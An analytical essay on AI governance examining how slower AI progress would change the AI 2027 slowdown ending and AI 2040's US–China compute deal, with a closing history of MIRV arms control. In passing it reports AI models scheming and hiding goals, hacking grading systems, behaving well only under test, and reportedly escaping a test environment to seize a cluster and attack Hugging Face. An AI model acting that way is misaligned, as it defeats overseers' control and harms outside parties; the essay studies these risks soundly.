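| Safer-2 is ready | January 2028 | October 2030 | It comes a month after DeepCent has drawn level |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | April 2031 | A short lead rules out more testing |
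| Treaty | July 2028 | October 2031 | Relative power matters more than months |

These dates are too mechanical for the political steps. A president can invoke a law in a month whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, and by April 2030 the United States will have a different president from the one in the story. What matters more is whether the American lead stretches along with the calendar. The relation is

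lead in months = gap in capability ÷ pace of progress.

In the scenario, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the real American lead over China at four to eight months, a range with the same midpoint. If one unit of capability is a month of progress at full pace, a six-month lead is six units. With that lead, OpenBrain could stop improving its models and spend six months on safety before DeepCent caught up.

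At half the pace, both companies advance 0.5 units per month. If the gap is still six units, DeepCent needs 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months to close it, so OpenBrain can spend a year on safety. But if DeepCent copies every American advance six months after it happens, the lead is still six months. OpenBrain advances only 6 × 0.5 = 3 units in that time, so the capability gap is half as large as before.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a two-month lead, but its safety work takes about three months, from the vote in October to Safer-2 in January, so it finishes about a month after the lead runs out. If AI progress were half as fast but the capability gap and the time needed for safety work stayed the same, the lead would grow to four months, and Safer-2 would be ready about a month before it ran out. If the rival instead stayed two months behind, OpenBrain would still be about a month late.

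Both results assume that the safety work takes three months at either pace, which is doubtful. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding in OpenBrain's safety research, so a chip shortage that slowed AI research would probably slow safety research too. If Safer-2 took six months, it would come two months late with a fixed gap and four months late with a fixed delay, leaving OpenBrain worse off than at full speed. The gain from a slower pace depends on safety research slowing less than the competition does.

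China's position is probably a mixture of the two cases. A developer that relies on its own ideas and chips must close the gap itself, while one that imitates trails by the time it takes to steal an algorithm or to train a model on the outputs of an American one (distillation). The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because so much of its progress depends on American work. If the American lead is six months, this implies that China would advance at about half its present pace without American models and algorithms. A deliberate American pause would therefore give researchers more time than the delay suggests, because the delay stays fixed only while the leader keeps producing something to copy.

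Measuring the lead in months can be misleading when the pace of progress is changing. In mid-2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, so DeepCent's six-month lag amounts to nine months of ordinary progress. By August 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because China has stolen Agent-2. But OpenBrain has been improving its algorithms at least ten times as fast as humans alone could, so those two months amount to at least twenty months of ordinary progress, more than double the earlier gap.

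Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by measuring how long Chinese developers take to match each American model and checking whether that lag changes when the pace of progress does. Mahmood's testimony to a US House committee cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average since 2023. An average over the whole period can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing the lag before and after the April 2024 speed-up might. The lag should have fallen by almost half if the gap is fixed and stayed the same if the delay is fixed, though changes in China's chip supply would complicate the comparison. Researchers could also measure how much Chinese progress slows when American companies block distillation.

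### How much of the ending depends on luck

Kokotajlo and his co-authors list luck among the reasons the ending works, and they call its assumptions about alignment optimistic. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the team had tried for some time to write an ending that would still go well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but they could not make the geopolitics seem realistic. He also agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places.

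AI 2027's slowdown ending could have gone wrong at several points. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 before it has built a successor loyal to itself. The committee's vote to slow down would have been a tie if one member had voted differently. According to a footnote in AI 2027, OpenBrain even enlists Agent-4's help in training Safer-1, and escapes sabotage. The new training method works within weeks. The AI-written safety case for Safer-4 turns out to be right, although the alignment team could not have found out in time if it had been wrong. The few officials and executives who control a superintelligence mostly leave the 2028 election alone.

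Slower progress would help with the steps where researchers are short of time, such as testing the training method and checking the safety case. It would not make an employee more likely to leak a memo or an official more likely to give up power. It could make a vote to slow down more or less likely. A longer lead would make slowing down seem like a smaller sacrifice, but the White House in the story is frightened partly because AI has surprised it all year, and slower progress would bring fewer surprises.

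Suppose the good outcome depends on five independent lucky events, each with a 70 percent chance. The chance that all five happen is about 17 percent. If extra time raises the chance of two of them to 90 percent, the combined chance rises to about 28 percent. That is a real improvement, though failure is still much more likely than success. These numbers are invented, but any ending that needs several things to go right can be unlikely even when each of them is likely.

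### What researchers could do with more time

Kokotajlo thinks the few months in the ending would probably not be enough for safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he argued that a capable and misaligned AI might conceal its goals until it no longer had to, so researchers could not count on learning from visible failures. He also expects several changes in how AI is built on the way to superintelligence, any of which could force developers to stop and redo a training run. Safer designs may also be slower. He gave the hypothetical example of an AI that passes unreadable internal states to its later self, which might be five times as efficient as one that reasons in English. A developer with a two-month lead could hardly accept such a loss of efficiency. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, told Axios that development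 should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He is more hopeful about a decade in which people first build honest AI researchers of roughly human ability. A billion copies of these, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. If he is right, delaying the takeoff would help safety research much less than lengthening it. If AI research is automated in 2040 instead of 2028 and superintelligence still follows within a year, researchers gain twelve years of human-only work but no extra time with AI researchers. If automation comes in 2028 but the takeoff lasts five years, they gain four years with AI researchers.

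Some safety work needs only time and people. Kokotajlo gives the example of removing flawed programming exercises from training data. Some exercises have no honest solution, so a model earns its reward by cheating. Finding and removing them is tedious, and companies in a race have more urgent things to do. Other work of this kind includes improving security against theft, training auditors, and testing whether AIs made by different companies can monitor one another. If someone funds this work, slower progress gives people more years to do it with the models they already have.

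Other safety research needs the dangerous models themselves. OpenBrain's researchers got their best evidence by questioning Agent-4 and developed their training method by experimenting on Safer-1. They could not have done either in 2025, when no model had goals like Agent-4's or the skill to hide them. The useful time for this work begins with the first model that schemes competently and ends with the first that nobody could stop, so slow progress before that period does not lengthen it.

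The value of the earlier research depends on whether its results apply to stronger systems. In a June 2026 interview summarised by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that he saw no compelling evidence that they would still work when AI went from human-level to superhuman. There are good reasons to worry about that step. People can judge the work of a system about as capable as an expert, but perhaps not the work of a much better one. A method that relies on reading a model's English reasoning is useless once the model stops reasoning in English. And a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, as Agent-4 does in the scenario.

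Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports early research more as a way to find problems than to solve them. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention an OpenAI training run, documented by early 2025, in which models hacked their grading system. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours notes that the models were looking for an answer key.

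Weaker models had already shown the same kind of cheating, but OpenAI's precautions did not prevent a much more serious case. The methods may still work on stronger models, since a company in a hurry may have applied them badly. Kokotajlo considers the incident a combination of behaviours that researchers had already seen separately, which supports studying weak systems.

AI has also begun to do safety research. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. Two people are a small comparison group. More importantly, progress on this problem could be scored, whereas Kokotajlo worries about failures that no test reveals. The result is some evidence that AI could speed up the measurable part of alignment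 research.

Large numbers of AI researchers would also need compute for their experiments. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human speed make algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast, because they have to wait for experiments. A billion safety researchers would presumably have to wait too. Their progress would depend on the share of compute their company set aside for safety, and companies have promised little. 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, recorded in October 2025, noted that no company had committed a particular fraction of its AI labour to safety. Slower progress would give companies more time for safety research but no stronger reason to do it.

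### Limits on American companies

A government could give companies a reason to slow down. On 28 July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that democratic processes should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any one company.

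In August, the AI Futures Project published proposals that the United States could adopt alone. One would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute directly on capabilities would.

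Because companies would have to publish their results, auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies would keep their newest code out of the experiments, which could make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and allow auditors to approve exceptions.

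The cost of such a cap rises as the growth of compute slows. Suppose a company spends half its compute on research and the rule cuts the effective share to 10 percent, a fivefold reduction. The time until it again has as much research compute as before is

log₂ 5 × the doubling time of its total compute.

Recovery takes 2.3 years if the total doubles every year, and 4.6 years if slow investment stretches the doubling time to two years. Weak demand would add to the cost, because a company without enough customers to use 70 percent of its chips would have to leave some idle or rent them out at a loss.

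The delay would also come too early. The AI Futures Project concedes that a fixed cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, when extra time is least useful. The United States can slow down alone for only about a year before China catches up. If it uses that year in 2027 and the dangerous models arrive in 2035, it may have no lead left that would let it slow down again.

There are still arguments for starting early. American restraint also slows Chinese companies that learn from American models. American security is poor enough that faster progress might give China better models to steal. Officials who wait for the automated coder may recognise it only after AI has passed a more dangerous milestone. The group agrees that aggressive limits make sense at about that milestone, but in August some members thought imposing them right away was clearly good, while others thought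 it neutral or only slightly good. All of them favoured trying moderate limits immediately.

Another of the group's proposals, better suited to an uncertain pace of progress, would let companies use AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At half the pace, a nine-month-old model is only as far behind the newest one as a four-and-a-half-month-old model would be at full pace, so the rule would slow research little. In an intelligence explosion, the same rule would slow research severely, without anyone having to forecast the explosion. The rule's weakness is enforcement, since auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research.

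In the long term, the group would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. In its example, eighteen months pass between the automated coder and TED-AI, and three leading companies each have a limit of roughly 1 percent per month. If every company used its full allowance and the risks were independent, the total risk over that period would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. Over three years, the same monthly limit would allow a total of 66 percent. To keep the total from rising on a slower path, regulators would have to tighten the monthly limit over time or set one limit for the whole period.

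IFP is more concerned about the benefits a slowdown would forgo, such as economic growth and cures for disease. It would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, IFP would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Until then, IFP recommends only measures that would be useful even if automated research never became dangerous. A trial safety minimum of 5 percent of a company's compute comes much closer to meeting that standard than the full cap does, because it would take little compute and other developers could use the published research whether or not an intelligence explosion came.

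## AI 2040's US–China deal if AI arrives later than planned

*AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China because the United States could slow down alone for only about a year. The AI Futures Project calls this deal Plan A. In the scenario, the two governments reach it in 2029, about a year before the automated coder would have appeared.

The scenario's default date for superintelligence, 2030, was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that 2030 was rather later than he expected. The group so allowed for a delay of a year or two, but not ten or fifteen. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, lists slower progress among the subjects its writer wished the scenario had covered.

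### How the deal works

China has reason to agree to the deal because it shares the American fear of losing control of AI, and because it is behind, so enforced parity with the US would improve its position. Neither government trusts the other, so they start with the chips, which inspectors can count. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them. Both governments license the buyers and put inspectors in the factories. They trace existing chips through the manufacturers' customer records and move them to registered data centres, where each country's auditors can check the other's machines.

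All training stops while this goes on. In the scenario it resumes in January 2030, although the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* explains that the parties could stay paused longer if they were not yet confident they could prevent model theft. After that, there are two kinds of data centre. Some only serve customers, whose use stays private, and slow connections between the chips make training there extremely inefficient. The others do research, and everything that happens in them becomes public.

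In the early 2030s, the US and Chinese governments set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. They pause in the mid-2030s at TED-AI, the level of top human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside sealed data centres. Around 2040, when people are confident they can trust the AIs, development continues to superintelligence.

In case the deal fails, the plan also lets each country destroy the other's new data centres using built-in kill switches. As a cruder safeguard, the American data centres are built in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

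The authors do not expect governments to do all this. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan. Ryan Greenblatt also thinks adoption is unlikely, but argues in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a partial or badly executed version would still help.

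These odds are for a scenario in which AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election. If AI progresses more slowly, it might not, and a deal in 2029 would be even less likely.

### What the deadlines depend on

Plan A's schedule depends on several processes, and slower AI progress would not delay them all equally.

Verification needs equipment that shows each side what the other's data centres are doing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special monitoring hardware. One design, described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, would work with existing chips and off-the-shelf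 parts and keep confidential data inside the building. But it has not been built, and nobody has tested it against attacks in a laboratory. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core tasks, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

The one to two years therefore have to be years of active work. Slower AI progress gives engineers more time but governments less reason to fund them. The sums are modest. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. IFP recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build test sites and one fully verifiable data centre, which they could do at any pace of AI progress.

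Once governments sign, the agreement starts to age. Friedman cites the group's estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, and

chance that the deal survives t years = 0.52^(t/10).

A deal signed in 2029 would have about a 35 percent chance of being intact in 2045, compared with 72 percent for one signed in 2040. These figures make the crude assumption that the risk of collapse is the same every year, while real arms-control agreements have lasted from a couple of years to several decades. A deal that restrains nobody for its first ten years might also provoke less opposition than Plan A, or lose its supporters sooner.

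As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training needs less hardware. Once a university's computers are enough, anyone could hide the machines, and a deal between rivals who distrust each other no longer works. Suppose a dangerous training run would need 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can find any cluster of more than 100. Software must then become 1,000 times as efficient before inspectors could miss the run. That takes 6.3 years if efficiency triples every year and 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. Better chips would shorten both periods. Inspection would work for longer if AI is late because algorithms improve slowly, but not if capabilities arrive on time and only adoption is slow.

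### How fast a compute overhang builds up

Plan A creates a compute overhang, because it holds software back at the brink of an intelligence explosion while companies keep building data centres. When compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches K times its original level after

t = ln K / ln g years.

| Annual growth in compute | Tenfold overhang | Hundredfold overhang |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (Plan A, 2030 to 2033) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
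| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

The middle row is close to the recent trend. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of compute will eventually grow as fast. Plan A's stock grows twice as fast at first, because the group wants AI to become more capable through added compute rather than new algorithms. According to Forethought, Plan A's stock then grows only 1.3-fold to twofold a year after 2033.

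The effect of an overhang is less certain. The group's best guess is that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo gave a factor of about three. In the scenario's default course, superintelligence arrives two months after TED-AI. If the same factors apply to each tenfold increase in compute, a hundredfold overhang would cut those two months to about a week by Kokotajlo's figure and to less than two days by the group's. In either case, a government that needed a week to confirm a violation would be too late to respond.

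These figures are measured from the brink, which is still years away on the slow path. A government that signed Plan A while AI progress was held up by the need for a new idea would add to the overhang that builds up anyway, because the plan encourages construction.

### How long a hidden project would need

Each side has to assume the other is hiding what it can. Astral Codex Ten reports that investigators could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent for a covert project. A passage from the scenario's supplement, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. This estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its rules competently.

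So far the United States has not stopped the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the compute in China. Investigators might still find many of these chips, since running a chip unnoticed for ten years is harder than smuggling it past customs.

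Old hidden chips keep a larger share of the world's compute when the total grows slowly. Over four years, the total grows 39-fold if it multiplies by 2.5 each year, but only fivefold if it multiplies by 1.5. A stockpile hidden at the start would therefore end up with almost eight times as large a share with the slower growth. Wear reduces this advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario understood that most such chips break after about five years of use.

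A covert project with 1.5 percent of the compute needs software about 67 times as efficient (1 ÷ 0.015) to do what the whole stock could do at the time of signing. This takes 3.8 years if efficiency triples every year and 10.4 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. Legal developers may be making the same gains, but unlike a covert project, they have to respect the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is more optimistic than the 3.8-year figure because the group expects a small project to improve its software more slowly than normal, since experiments also need compute. If a tenfold cut in compute makes an explosion six times as slow, a 67-fold cut makes it about 26 times as slow, and an explosion that would normally take six months takes 13 years. With Kokotajlo's factor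 of three in place of six, the same explosion takes less than four years. The group's estimate therefore depends heavily on how much a cut in compute slows progress, and the group and its director have given quite different values for that.

A covert project also doesn't have to match the whole world. A project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute needs only a 13-fold gain in efficiency to match a single company with 20 percent, OpenBrain's original share in *AI 2027*. That takes 2.4 years if efficiency grows threefold a year and 6.4 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

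Plan A makes research public, so a covert project could copy the algorithms. The group therefore proposes restricting algorithmic progress and letting legal AI grow through compute, which nobody can copy. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* objected that a human brain needs only about one petaFLOP (a million billion operations) per second. The group's median estimate of hidden compute was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough by this measure to run at least 1.5 million brains if a covert project discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain.

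In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone replied to a similar objection that radically new designs have rarely worked with far less compute than the leading systems use. They also didn't see why Plan A would lead to more effort to find such a design. This answer is reasonable while present methods keep improving, but it is weaker if AI is late because those methods have stalled. Progress would then resume only when somebody found a new design, and nobody can tell in advance how much hardware it would need.

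### Whether to sign early or wait

One of Plan A's authors, replying to readers of *Additional research for Plan A*, expects a deal to be politically easier later, when AI has larger effects on the world. But covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The author thinks starting a year before the automated coder arrives looks very good, and starting significantly earlier looks even better. If the automated coder is 15 years away, it is doubtful that starting significantly earlier is better, because the treaty might not last until then.

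Governments could avoid an all-or-nothing choice by signing the deal in parts. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations that either side can reverse, such as notifying each other of large projects and opening declared civilian data centres to limited inspection. Kokotajlo now regrets that the scenario has almost no serious regulation before the international deal. He thinks China would be more likely to join if the United States had already introduced good regulation at home. Which parts should come first depends on why AI is late.

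**If compute or money grows more slowly,** governments should wait before they limit capabilities, because an overhang takes almost six years to reach a factor of ten, engineers have time to finish the verification equipment, and there is little public alarm to support anything stricter. But they should start registering chips early, because chips that disappear now will remain a larger share of the total, and each government can begin with its own companies.

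**If present methods stall until a new idea comes**, an early deal makes sense, but only for hardware. Nobody can set a sensible ceiling for AI whose design is still unknown, but chips may pile up in the meantime. The new idea could also arrive with less than a year's warning, and verification takes at least a year to prepare. Political interest will probably be low after several years of disappointing progress, which is a reason to ask only for a declaration of compute, working monitors, and a trigger that would halt large training runs.

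**AI automates research but progress does not compound.** The US and China should sign the deal as soon as the monitoring equipment works. Politicians would find it hard to ignore AI that does most research, and that AI could help engineers finish the equipment. But the deal should limit compute, which Plan A does not. Davidson points out in an article for Forethought that a shortage of compute may be the only thing preventing an intelligence explosion. If so, Plan A's hundredfold increase in compute could cause the explosion the plan was meant to prevent.

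**Capabilities advance but adoption is slow.** AI would become dangerous on roughly Plan A's schedule, but the effects that voters notice, such as unemployment, would come years later. Governments should therefore start preparing verification at once and sign the deal as soon as it is ready, rather than wait for public pressure. To justify acting before most people saw a problem, they would need evidence from inside the companies, of the kind METR collected at Anthropic.

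Waiting would also change what each country gains from the deal. Before the deal in *AI 2040*, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute and China has 8 percent. Forethought reports that by 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent. China also gets the American algorithms. Friedman argues that the concessions that make the deal attractive to China are the ones most likely to make the United States reject it. If Chinese chip-making closed much of the gap by the 2040s, the United States would have less to give up, but China would have less reason to want a tie. It isn't clear which change would matter more.

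### A longer pause, fewer chips or the threat of sabotage

Some researchers want to stop AI development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's AI. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of halt Plan S, and some people in the debate want one lasting more than 25 years.

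The group would prefer a halt if it expected the agreement to be stable and if more capable AI did little to help safety research. It thinks even a well-run halt could quite plausibly collapse within a decade or so. At the failure rate the group estimates for Plan A, an agreement would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work, doubts the other half of the argument. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, and thinks Plan A is valuable mainly for the evidence it might produce for a halt. This disagreement is less pressing at first on the slow path, because AI could not yet do expert alignment research. A halt would also give up less while AI was advancing slowly, but it would use up years of the treaty's term when there was little to stop.

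Restricting chips instead of research might work better over a long period. One commenter on the scenario's announcement proposed letting algorithms improve while keeping compute scarce, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another proposed also destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If that agreement failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, whereas if Plan A failed, both countries would be left with a huge overhang.

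The second commenter also thought governments would be better at controlling physical objects than ideas. In their example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new technique. By the time American officials work out that the technique makes AI more likely to scheme, companies in several countries are using it.

One of the authors replied that dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would give a hidden project a bigger advantage. With almost no other advanced chips in the world, 100,000 secret ones could give their owner a real advantage, especially if the project kept improving its algorithms for ten years. Another reader objected that limits on data centres fail if researchers publish an algorithm that runs on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication as governments do for nuclear weapons. The authors' side answered that such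 secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

Davidson favours a milder version, in which compute stays roughly fixed and developers slowly improve the software. Its main disadvantage is that smaller models may need to reason in more efficient internal states that people cannot read, whereas large models can reason in readable text. Its advantage is that governments can change their minds and build data centres later, whereas owners will resist destroying those they already have. When nobody knows whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045, that is a strong argument for limiting the growth of compute first, but it does not justify demolishing factories, which would be an enormous loss if the danger never came.

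Countries could also try to deter each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any project that raced toward superintelligence. This is known as mutual assured AI malfunction, and Mowshowitz treats Plan A's destruction clause as a version of it. In the scenario's more one-sided Plan B, the United States slows down slightly and holds China back with strict export controls, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, military strikes.

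For such a threat to work, a country must detect a violation quickly, be able to destroy the rival's compute quickly and be willing to do so. Davidson worries most that it would not be willing. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter a country from carrying out its threat. If China destroyed American data centres after catching the United States cheating, it would lose its own, and by the late 2030s most of its economy might depend on them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that states would also hesitate to sign an agreement under which failed bargaining could wipe out a growing part of their economies. Friedman adds that exposed data centres might tempt a country to strike first during a false alarm.

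Deterrence would be easiest if compute had grown slowly, because an intelligence explosion that took months would leave time to detect it and respond. After a long stall with plentiful chips, the response might have to come within days. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. A government seems unlikely to agree to that years before the danger appeared, and several later governments seem unlikely to keep the threat believable while nothing happened.

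### What a premature deal would cost

Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but thinks people who do not should openly oppose Plan A "or anything like Plan A". If the danger stays distant, they can object that the deal delays the benefits of AI and gives too much power to the governments that run it.

Kokotajlo answered the first criticism by telling Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want the growth. Under the slowdown in his scenario, economic growth still reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Even if AI stopped improving today, he expects its spread over the next 20 years to change society about as much as the internet did.

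The first part of this answer depends on AI being able to do most human work by the early 2030s. On the slow path it could not, so the deal would have no such boom to offer. The deal's ceiling would not delay anything, because nobody could reach it. The losses would come from the rest of the agreement: the initial halt in training, the cost of building data centres abroad, and a duty to publish that makes research less profitable. Investors would react immediately, and one commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock-market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one that would follow the destruction of the chip industry. These losses would begin with the deal, even if superintelligence were 20 years away.

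The US and Chinese governments would control the supply of advanced chips and could ban algorithms. Other countries would join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Friedman thinks the plan needs an American government with something like China's control over industry, and warns that AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. Officials who gained these powers to prevent an imminent intelligence explosion might keep them even if it didn't happen.

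Kokotajlo replies that power will concentrate anyway if nobody acts, in a few American companies or in a government that takes them over. Under Plan A, companies in other countries can use the published research to catch up, and courts and legislators can see how developers train their AIs. The share of the world's compute outside the United States and China rises from 12 percent to 45 percent by 2040. The reply is good if AI is about to give its owners overwhelming power. Otherwise, there is much less concentration to prevent. Publishing research would still spread knowledge, but joint control of chips would itself concentrate power by giving two governments influence over every other country's computing for as long as the agreement lasted.

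## When past weapons agreements were reached

Slower AI progress would give governments more years to negotiate, but that helps only if they use them, and with other weapons they often have not. Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers 22 years before governments adopted one, and diplomats discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed to start drafting rules. The United States and the Soviet Union had less than two years in which they could easily have verified a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. They did not agree to one, though lack of time was not the main reason.

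### Missiles with several warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, allows one missile to drop nuclear warheads on several targets. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs because they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. But MIRVs also made a crisis more dangerous, because a few missiles carrying them could destroy many enemy missiles in their silos, giving an advantage to whoever fired first.

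President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, as Kieninger recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history that draws on declassified American records. In January 1967 State Department officials proposed a ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs, and Johnson invited the Soviet government to talks. Soviet leaders stalled because they were in the middle of a huge missile build-up and wanted to draw level before they negotiated. They were ready by June 1968. The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August. Days later Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place. The next president, Richard Nixon, did not begin them until November 1969.

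The delay mattered because a ban was much easier to check before the tests were over. According to *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a report by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, each country could watch the other's test flights from a distance. Once the missiles were in their silos, nobody could count the warheads without on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had always opposed. After one side had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them, the other would have to assume it was deploying them. The subcommittee called this the "point of no return" and found no firm evidence that either side had reached it.

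The Pentagon planned to finish its tests in June 1970, 22 months after the first one. The talks opened 15 months into that period, so negotiators had seven months before the tests were due to end. If American engineers had worked at half the speed, the tests would have taken 44 months and the negotiators would have had 29.

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Nixon forbade him to present the idea and barred the delegation from raising MIRVs or exploring Soviet views on them.

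In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House offered to ban testing and deploying MIRVs, but not producing them. It added a demand for on-site inspection so that the Soviet Union would refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Each government's proposal allowed the step it still needed to take, which was production for the United States and testing for the Soviet Union.

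American officials disagreed about whether they could have enforced a real ban. An advisory committee under John McCloy and a group of scientists who advised Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought American intelligence could monitor one without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less sure. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, written in August 1969, stated that American intelligence could detect full-range tests of the familiar kind but might miss others. Witnesses had told the House subcommittee that the Soviets might escape detection by releasing only one of a missile's warheads, or by testing inside a cloud of chaff that confused American radar. To prevent this, the subcommittee proposed agreed rules for all missile tests.

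Wheeler's other objections would have applied even with perfect monitoring. He argued that the United States needed MIRVs to offset some 300 Soviet missile launchers then under construction. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, concludes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that verification was hardly decisive. Hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and the freedom to build them.

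Whether Soviet leaders would have accepted a serious offer is unknown. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger claimed that they had ignored American hints about a MIRV ban. Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2009), found this a bit disingenuous and asked why anyone would only hint at such an important subject. Kieninger's evidence supports Krepon, since the American delegates had orders not to raise a ban. But William Hyland, who worked closely with Kissinger, doubted that the White House could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviets.

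The SALT I accords of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. According to most histories, the United States had begun deploying multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1970, though Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972. In June 1972 the White House counted 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones.

The advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973, deployed them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year. Its missiles were larger and could carry more. According to the Defense Department's official history, a couple of hundred of them could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

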